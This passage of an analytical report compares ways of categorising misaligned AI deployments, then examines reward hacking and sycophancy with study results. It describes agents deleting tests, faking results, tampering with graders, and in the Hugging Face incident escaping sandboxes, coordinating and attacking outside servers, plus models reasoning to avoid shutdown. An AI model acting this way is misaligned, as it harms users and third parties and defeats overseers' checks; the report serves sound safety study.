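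Most of the disagreement came from MiniMax M2.5, whose rankings of the sessions had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.73 with those of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Those two judges ranked the sessions similarly, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The estimated frequency of reward hacking could therefore depend on which judge an analyst used. Anthropic found that even when a single judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. It also found signs that GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did.

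Checks of judges against human readers have been small. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an annotator reviewed ten sessions for each of three judges without seeing the judges' verdicts. One judge agreed with the annotator on only 7 of 10, and the researchers attributed the disagreements to the annotator misreading the rubric. They may be right, but a rubric that a careful human misreads also defines its categories poorly. The researchers say the check was meant to catch badly miscalibrated judges, since ten sessions are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

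High agreement can also be misleading when the behavior is rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compares automatic labels with human ones, including labels for whether an agent verified its work. The humans found no verification in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always reported none would have agreed with them 93 percent of the time. The real detector's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

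The frequency of a rare category is similarly hard to estimate. Suppose 2 percent of deployments involve sabotage, and a judge catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 6.7 percent of all deployments, more than three times the true figure, and nearly three-quarters of those flags would be wrong. The most worrying categories are probably the rarest, so this error would affect them most.

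### Sorting by motive

The other option is to name types after motives. A motive here is the aim that best explains and predicts what a model does, whether or not the model experiences anything.

Ajeya Cotra proposed three influential categories of motive in a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Another post on the blog, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, summarizes them with the story of a rich eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run the family company. Among the applicants, "saints" want to help, "sycophants" want to please the child in the short run, even at the child's long-term expense, and "schemers" want the wealth and power for themselves. The child can judge them only by a work trial, and all three types have reason to do well in it.

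Cotra's term "sycophant" covers much more than sycophantic conduct. A model that pleases its graders by faking test results is a sycophant in her sense, even if it never flatters anyone.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "training-gamers" for models that do well in training for their own reasons, and he sorts them by motive. Terminal training-gamers value the reward itself. Instrumental training-gamers, or schemers, perform well to gain power later. Some schemers do so specifically to stop training from changing their goals.

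Later writers have divided the middle ground. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, so are several similar kinds of model, and calls the whole family "fitness-seekers". A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that one round of training scores. Another model might want developers to deploy it, regardless of reward. Anders's *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* splits reward-seekers by how far ahead they look. Anders rates those that care only about the current episode as most likely, and thinks it moderately likely that some will protect their goals from training to gain later rewards. Models that do this would act much like Carlsmith's schemers, which blurs the boundary between the types.

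The case for sorting by motive is that motives should affect consequences. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seekers as "notably safer" in many ways than classic schemers. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that fitness-seekers are safer because they would probably behave in deployment much as they did in training, and their unwanted aims are likely to be limited in scope and time. The commenter considers a misaligned schemer close to the worst case for an AI takeover, and also worries about a schemer with good aims, because it would still resist correction.

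Redwood Research calls its own analysis speculative, and there are no data on whether schemers do more harm than fitness-seekers, because nobody has a set of deployments with known motives. A model may also have no single motive to sort by. The behavioral selection post lists jumbles of motives alongside schemers and fitness-seekers as possible results of training, and Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent.

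### One deleted test

The deleted-test scenario helps compare the two approaches. A coding agent works on card payment settlement software with a defect that once double-charged 1,402 cardholders. Only one automated test detects the defect. The agent removes that test, the status board turns green, and the new version ships with the defect.

Suppose two models make this same change, one to turn the board green and the other to weaken the company's safeguards. The direct harm is the same, because the defect will double-charge the same customers in either case. Knowing the motive would not help someone estimate the consequences of this one act.

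Motive matters a great deal over a deployment-year. If engineers restore the test and make the board turn red whenever a test is deleted, the first model has no further reason to delete tests. The second still has a reason to weaken something else, and may do so where no test exists. A single "deletes tests" category would include both models, so its estimate of average harm would be wrong once the engineers made this fix. A reactor study has the same problem if it puts pump and valve accidents in one category.

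The company in the scenario has a written policy for setting aside tests that fail for reasons outside the software, and the agent cites it. A third, well-meaning model might delete the test because it misread that policy. It would leave the same record in the code as the other two models without being misaligned.

Researchers have tried several ways of inferring motive. One is to read the model's written reasoning. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), models learned from a monitoring file about a company policy and then complied with it, for instance by bypassing a tool that checks code for errors. An AI judge sorted each case by the reasoning the model had written beforehand:

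- The model complied to avoid shutdown so that it could go on helping users.
- The model complied to avoid shutdown for its own sake.
- The model was simply following the policy.
- The model had some other reason.

In one example, a model selling subscriptions weighed a shop's savings of $60 a month against all the future visitors it could not help if the company withdrew the model, and sided with the future visitors. Someone who saw only the sale would not have known this. But reading a model's written reasoning reveals its motive only if that reasoning reflects what drives the model. Petri has a dimension for reasoning that does not match the output. Some developers also hide part of their models' reasoning from outsiders.

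Another way to tell motives apart is to change the circumstances and see whether the conduct changes. The work on contrastive belief updates does this by making a model's beliefs about the grader differ from its beliefs about the developer. A model that tracks the developer's intentions will then act differently from one that tracks the grader. In the case of the deleted test, researchers could convince the model that the grader penalizes deletions. A model that tracks the grader should then leave the test alone.

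The second model might leave it alone too, if it were scheming and thought that good behavior would earn it more access later. This kind of experiment can distinguish models that follow the developer from models that follow the grader, but it can't easily distinguish a reward-seeker from a patient schemer. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking and scheming to differ most in their consequences.

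### Recording attributes instead

Surry's seven-letter codes suggest a way to avoid the choice, because they record neither what went wrong nor why. An equivalent code for a deployment might record what the model has permission to change, whether anyone checks its work, how many people depend on it, and whether its misconduct continues after a correction. Recording whether misconduct continues would capture some of the difference between the two test-deleting models without anyone having to infer their motives.

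The published scheme closest to this may be that of Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Chin describes six kinds of catastrophic risk, from chemical and biological weapons to a gradual loss of control over AI, using seven attributes:

- Whether the harm is intentional.
- Whether it comes from a capability or from a failure.
- Whether humans, AI systems or both cause it.
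- Whether one system or several are involved.
- Whether the path to harm is linear.
- Whether the harm spreads beyond those directly involved.
- Whether it is a direct or a secondary effect.

Chin also traces an example of each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences, much as an accident sequence does. But the scheme does not sort misaligned deployments or use plant damage states. The example for chemical and biological weapons starts with a model that has dangerous capabilities, whether or not it is misaligned. Most of the seven attributes concern how a harm comes about, information that a damage state is supposed to make unnecessary.

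Some of the values would also mislead anyone estimating consequences. Chin classes the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that it falls mainly on those directly involved, but gives mass injury and death as the consequence in the same example. The error may matter little for Chin's purpose, because the attributes were chosen to match risks with countermeasures.

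## Reward hacking as a category

Reward hacking is a good candidate category to test first because researchers have counted instances of it in many models and investigators have documented one serious case in detail.

### What counts as reward hacking

In a well-known early example, an AI agent playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the problem in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be how good output y really is as a response to task x, and let r̃(x, y) be the score it receives in training. The difference is the proxy gap:

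> Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*.

This definition describes a change over the course of training, but anyone sorting deployments also needs to recognize reward hacking in a single session. Testers have more practical definitions for that. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task should not allow. AISI's definition does not require intent to deceive.

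A deployed model usually has no grader assigning it a reward, but it does have checks that stand in for success, such as automated tests or a client's quick look at the result. In deployment, reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the job. In one test question by Chen and colleagues, a student plans to judge advice on a research paper by how many relevant references the advice includes. The misaligned answer is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not.

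Honest error differs from reward hacking in what the model would do if the check were perfect. A model that misunderstands a problem would still write the same faulty program, which the check would catch, but a model that was exploiting the check would have no reason to take its shortcut. A saboteur, like the model that deleted a test to weaken the company's safeguards, would have a reason to cause damage even if nobody scored the work.

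These tests work less well for a model that hacks out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult software tests without reasoning about rewards. Such a model might keep skipping them even if this lowered its score. Reward hacking is also hard to distinguish from honest error. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described forbidden actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

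### How training teaches it

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking can develop in four steps:

1. Developers can't measure everything they want, so they score a substitute. The scorer may be a model trained on human preferences, an AI judge or a set of automatic tests.
2. The substitute loses information. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, as Wang and colleagues point out.
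3. Over many attempts, the model happens on some that score well without doing the job.
4. Training makes those attempts more likely, because the score contains no sign of how the model earned it.

A simplified case with two options shows how strong the pressure can be. Suppose the model hacks with probability p and otherwise tries honestly, and the average scores for the two are R(hack) and R(honest). The model's overall average is p × R(hack) + (1 − p) × R(honest). If θ is the log-odds of hacking, ln(p / (1 − p)), the average score changes with θ at the rate

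> p(1 − p) × [R(hack) − R(honest)]

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the score, and the true value of the work, r\*, does not appear in the expression for that update. If the model never produces the hack, the hack's probability, p, is 0 and training cannot reinforce it. A more capable model that tries more things therefore has more chances to learn to hack.

The incentive to hack is strongest on impossible tasks. An honest attempt always scores 0, so hacking earns more on average even if reviewers catch 90 percent of hacks and give them no credit. Developers can change this by penalizing the hacks they catch or by rewarding a model that stops and reports that the task is broken. However, penalties may teach the model to hide its hacks better, because the hacks that reviewers miss still earn full reward.

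OpenAI found cases of this process when it reviewed the training of the model behind the Hugging Face incident. In one, according to its technical report on the incident, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a weakness in the setup to get into the place where the original was stored, and copied it. OpenAI acknowledged that the copy earned a reward, which reinforced the behavior. Such attempts became more common over the training run. The company also noted that users sometimes want a capable agent to take shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones in training.

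Training can also make a model more responsive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run, all before any safety training. They used the contrastive belief test, which sets a model's beliefs about its grader against its beliefs about other authorities. The grader's influence grew from the early stages to the late ones, while the influence of users and developers stayed comparatively flat. Reward hacking may also spread into wider misalignment, which would affect whether the damage categories can be kept apart.

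### How often models do it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into reward hacking while measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

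METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust. It also reported that the model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested with its standard setup.

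Other testers have published rates for many models. AISI counted attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the results for each model. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of the company's system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site All Things How gives those for Opus 4.7. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take improper shortcuts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* covers a similar test with 25 scenarios, run by the security company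 Gray Swan.

| Test | Lowest rate listed | Highest rate listed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | 7.8% (Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic's impossible coding problems | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) | 45% (Opus 4.6 and 4.7) |
| The same problems, with an instruction not to hack | 12.5% (Opus 4.7) | 37.5% (Opus 4.6) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

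Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of AISI's runs but in 45 percent of attempts at Anthropic's impossible problems. Opus 5.5 scored 11 percent on CheatBench and 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. These figures differ partly because the tests differ, and none of them is a rate for ordinary use. To estimate the rate for a deployment, an analyst would also need to know how often its users ask for something impossible or badly specified, and nobody seems to have published that.

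Telling the models not to hack cut Opus 4.7's hacking rate by nearly three-quarters but Opus 4.6's by only a sixth. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained the models. Its figures are lower bounds, since the AI monitor that reviewed the sessions may have missed some cases.

### Four paths to harm

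For most reward hacking, the expected harm over a period is roughly

> H = N × h × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of tasks, h is the chance of a hack on each task, d is the chance that someone catches the hack before anyone relies on the result, and L is the average loss when a hack isn't caught in time. However, these quantities mean different things on different paths.

**False reports of success.** A model hands over work that looks finished but isn't. In the Center for AI Safety's tests of freelance work, for example, an agent used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The harm depends on how many such jobs people give the model and what they do with the results. It also depends heavily on the detection rate d, which is easy to overestimate. A client's inspection may catch 90 percent of honest mistakes but almost no hacks, because hacks succeed by passing inspection. Analysts should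 therefore measure d on actual hacks. They can't rely on asking the model, since models don't consistently admit cheating.

The damage from faulty code in use depends on how many people use the software and how long the defect stays in it. One hack can harm many people, as in the payment system with the deleted test. Estimating the damage would require knowing the number of users, the chance that a human reviewer or a second test catches the change, and whether the agent has permission to release software by itself. A hack in a program that someone runs once and throws away might do no damage.

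**Corrupted safety tests.** Hamin and Edelman note in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that developers, users and independent evaluators use test results to make decisions. When a model cheats on a test, counting the cheat as a success exaggerates what the model can do, which may lead to unnecessary caution, while counting it as a failure may hide an ability the model would have shown if it had worked honestly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

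A good score on an honesty test might mean only that the model has worked out that the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues gave o3 checkpoints a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. What the model had learned about the grader's preferences affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late checkpoint than in the early one.

Estimating the harm from this path requires knowing how many decisions depend on a test, how close the result was to a threshold, and whether the decision-makers had other evidence. The formula above doesn't capture this harm well, because the main effect is to let more misaligned models into use. In the terms of a nuclear study, this raises the frequency of damage states rather than the consequences of any one of them.

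Models sometimes commit unauthorized acts to reach a score, such as breaking or trying to break into systems. During a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. Estimating this kind of harm requires knowing the model's permissions, which other systems it can reach, how many copies run at once, how long each may keep trying, and whether anyone is watching. The number of tasks matters less, since a single session can do most of the damage.

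### The Hugging Face incident

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious documented case of the fourth path. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

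Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one.

On July 8, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. They divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

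Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They kept going because ExploitGym's published description led them to expect a second check of whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool that check, including changing the target software, altering the records of their own actions and tampering with the grading.

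On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on the company. Between July 11 and July 13, by OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster by July 19, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

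None of this could have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the test never ran the second check, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

The two main accounts disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR found that the agents seemed mainly interested in understanding how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers. METR's version fits the evidence better, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of them had the correct flag before the attack. METR's evidence is limited, though, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its report also left out the earlier activity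 in training and what happened after July 13.

On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score by illegitimate means, which is reward hacking by any of the definitions above. But some of their behavior fits the label less well. Agents with little hope of passing their own tasks risked their scores by running experiments to gather information for the others. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. An analyst who saw only that part of the record might call it power-seeking.

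Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond the limits of their task. A few refused to take part for that reason, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own review, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was a side effect of the agents pursuing their goals, which separates the case from sabotage.

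### Is reward hacking low-damage?

There is some support for treating reward hacking as a low-damage category. OpenAI says that most hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Hacking is also fairly easy to see at present, which METR found somewhat reassuring in June because a company that catches overt cheating would probably catch more worrying conduct too. METR added that it might worry more if future models cheated much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

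The Hugging Face incident also happened in testing, with safeguards off and much larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers get. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the prompt and software of the public ChatGPT. The company says its monitoring system, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

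A hundredfold reduction doesn't make up for the scale of public use if that use is more than a hundred times as large as the test. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, while a popular product handles many millions of conversations. However, few customers give a model an impossible hacking task and leave it to work for days. The comparison also comes from OpenAI and covers a single test. Most importantly, the sandbox did not protect Hugging Face, whose staff had no part in the test, so a damage count has to include testing.

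In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the incident a major warning shot. But it was a single incident, and the damage was limited compared with what the same access might have allowed. The aftermath was still expensive, with the outside investigators alone using roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

The low-damage claim is probably right about the typical case, but a consequence estimate needs the average, which can depend almost entirely on rare cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 99,999 hacks cost $50 each and one costs $10 million. The single case accounts for two-thirds of the total cost and raises the average from $50 to $150. An analyst who sampled a thousand of these hacks would almost certainly miss it and report an average of $50.

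Harms from reward hacking range from a few useless references in a student's paper to a break-in at another company, so the label alone fails as a damage category by the standard used for reactor accidents. The severity of a case depends mostly on features of the deployment, such as whether anyone checks the work by a method the model can't exploit and which other systems the model can reach.

Reward hacking cases are probably best divided by whether the model can get into other systems. A model that can only return text or code to a user does damage through what people do with the result, so they have a chance to catch problems first. That check can be bypassed when the model has access to other systems, because it can do damage before anyone has looked at its work.

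A list of permissions would not be enough to record a model's reach. The ExploitGym agents were given no internet access and no way to contact one another, but they got both by exploiting weaknesses that their developers had not found. An analyst would therefore have to estimate what a model could reach if it tried, and revise that estimate for each more capable model.

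## Sycophancy as a category

A sycophantic model can do harm without access to other systems, because the damage comes from what it tells its users. It might give up a correct answer when a user objects, or praise a bad business plan. It might also approve of the user as a person, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls social sycophancy. In the paper's example, a user who admits doing something wrong is told that they did what was right for them. A test that only counts agreement with a user's claims would miss this, since the reply contradicts what the user said.

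*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) splits sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Researchers made some chatbots more sycophantic and others less, and people's ratings of the two groups differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only 0.46 on excitement, so an enthusiastic tone is a weak sign of sycophancy. Uncritical agreement probably also causes most of the damage, since cheerful wording does little harm when the advice is sound.

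### How training on approval produces it

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the training maximizes

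> E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over the chatbot's answers. π is the chatbot in training and π₀ is the version it started from. KL measures how much the two differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The expression has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters slightly prefer agreement, training can make a model agree much more often. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and raters pick the flattering one 60 percent of the time. A standard reward model then scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the maximum of the expression, the odds of the flattering answer are 1.5^(1/β) times what they were before. If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a chatbot that flattered users 10 percent of the time before this training would do so about 86 percent of the time afterward.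 The numbers in this example are invented, and developers combine many reward signals and don't train all the way to the maximum.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, presents this origin of sycophancy as a hypothesis. OpenAI unintentionally came close to demonstrating it on April 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it on April 28. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

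According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the new model seemed slightly off, but it did well in trials with users, so OpenAI released it. Those trials also relied on users' reactions, which made them a poor check on a model that had learned to please users.

### Scores in 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

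Some newer models are slightly less sycophantic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10 in about 4,000 automated audits, against 1.77 for Opus 5. Across eight companies, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 54 models with 60 standard opening messages and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.

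Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test, *DelusionEval*, from 589 conversation histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and asked an AI judge whether the reply showed certain behaviors. Sycophancy rates ranged from 9.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B to 37.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored about 21 percent, roughly the same as the much older GPT-4 Turbo, but it reinforced delusions in 15.6 percent of replies, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o.

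The chatbots in the original conversations had a sycophancy rate of 62.2 percent, but comparing newer models with that figure makes them look better than they are. The researchers chose those conversations because the replies were harmful, so even an unchanged model would look better on a second attempt. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 35.5 percent when they ran it again on the same conversations. The judge model's scores are also rough. In earlier work, a different model given the same instructions agreed with human labels 77.9 percent of the time.

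A low sycophancy score did not make a model safe. Qwen3.5-9B, the least sycophantic model, discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 percent of the replies tested for it, while GPT-5.4, which was about twice as sycophantic, discouraged them in 63.2 percent. Long conversations also made some behaviors worse. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

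### Effects on judgment and relationships

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also trusted the model more.

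In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and the effects were larger. Telling them the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. In the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, which may partly explain the results. The experiments measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so they do not show how many people went on to apologize.

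Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how agreement can mislead someone who is trying to learn. They asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another example. When the examples came from a random list that followed the rule, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's ordinary behavior, only 5.9 percent did.

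A participant who guesses "increases by two" and receives 8-10-12 will take it as support, although the example fits the true rule just as well. Batista and Griffiths showed that this can mislead even a perfect reasoner who wrongly assumes that the examples are unbiased. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first example and d₁ a new example chosen to fit the user's guess. Averaged over guesses and examples,

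> E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

Users as a group get no closer to the truth, while each becomes surer of their initial guess. In the experiment, participants whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and validating found the rule 11.8 percent of the time, no worse than those using the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the tone. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reached a similar result with a mathematical model, in which even a chatbot limited to true statements could lead an ideal reasoner into false beliefs by selecting only the facts that confirmed them.

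Effects over longer periods appear to be small. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 against 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the time people spent with others did not change significantly.

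The main evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without a chatbot's help. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it made choices less extreme, bringing the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

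These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The experiments on personal conflicts compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more balanced one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one but still better than none. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people's choices no longer differed significantly from the choices of people without a chatbot. The right comparison for a damage category is with an honest model, because analysts want to know how much harm the misalignment adds.

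### Delusions and signs of distress

The evidence is weakest for the most severe harms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

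Because the participants came forward after being harmed, the logs can't show how common such harm is. But in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional statements fit the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have become delusional without a chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that sycophancy contributes to delusions by interacting with a user's existing vulnerabilities, a mechanism they call provisional.

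*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* reports estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people who show possible suicidal planning or intent.

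These figures count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are ill for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. The estimates also come from automated analysis that has not been peer reviewed, as the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cautions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that a recent update cut inadequate responses by 65 to 80 percent. Expert reviewers found smaller improvements over GPT-4o, of 39 to 52 percent. Neither figure measures how many people the change helped.

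### Adding up many small harms

With reward hacking, a single case can account for most of the total loss. Sycophancy usually harms one person at a time, mostly in minor ways, so the total depends chiefly on how many people use the model and how often. For one kind of harm, the expected number of cases is

> H = U × E × ΔR

U is the number of people using the model, E is the number of sycophantic replies each person receives over the period, and ΔR is the risk each such reply adds compared with an honest one. Analysts would calculate this separately for each kind of harm, since a missed apology and a psychiatric emergency shouldn't be counted together.

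The table gives inputs for one grave harm, a serious psychiatric episode that would not have happened with an honest model.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 560,000 | OpenAI's 0.07 percent of 800 million weekly users |
| Messages per person per week that touch on a delusion | 20 | Invented |
| Share of replies that reinforce the delusion | 15.6% | GPT-5.4's rate in *DelusionEval* |
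| Added risk of a serious episode per such reply | 1 in 1,000,000 | Invented |

Each person would receive about 3.1 harmful replies a week. Over a year, that comes to about 91 million harmful replies and 91 serious episodes. If the added risk per reply were 1 in 100,000, there would be about 910 episodes. These figures are only an illustration, since two of the four inputs are invented. The 15.6 percent is probably too high for ordinary use because it comes from conversations chosen for being harmful. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult mental health tests do not represent average traffic.

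Such a small added risk would be hard to measure in an experiment. If all 1,364 people in the three-week trial had received harmful replies at this rate, researchers would expect about 0.01 serious episodes. An analyst would need records from millions of users and a way to tell which episodes would have happened anyway.

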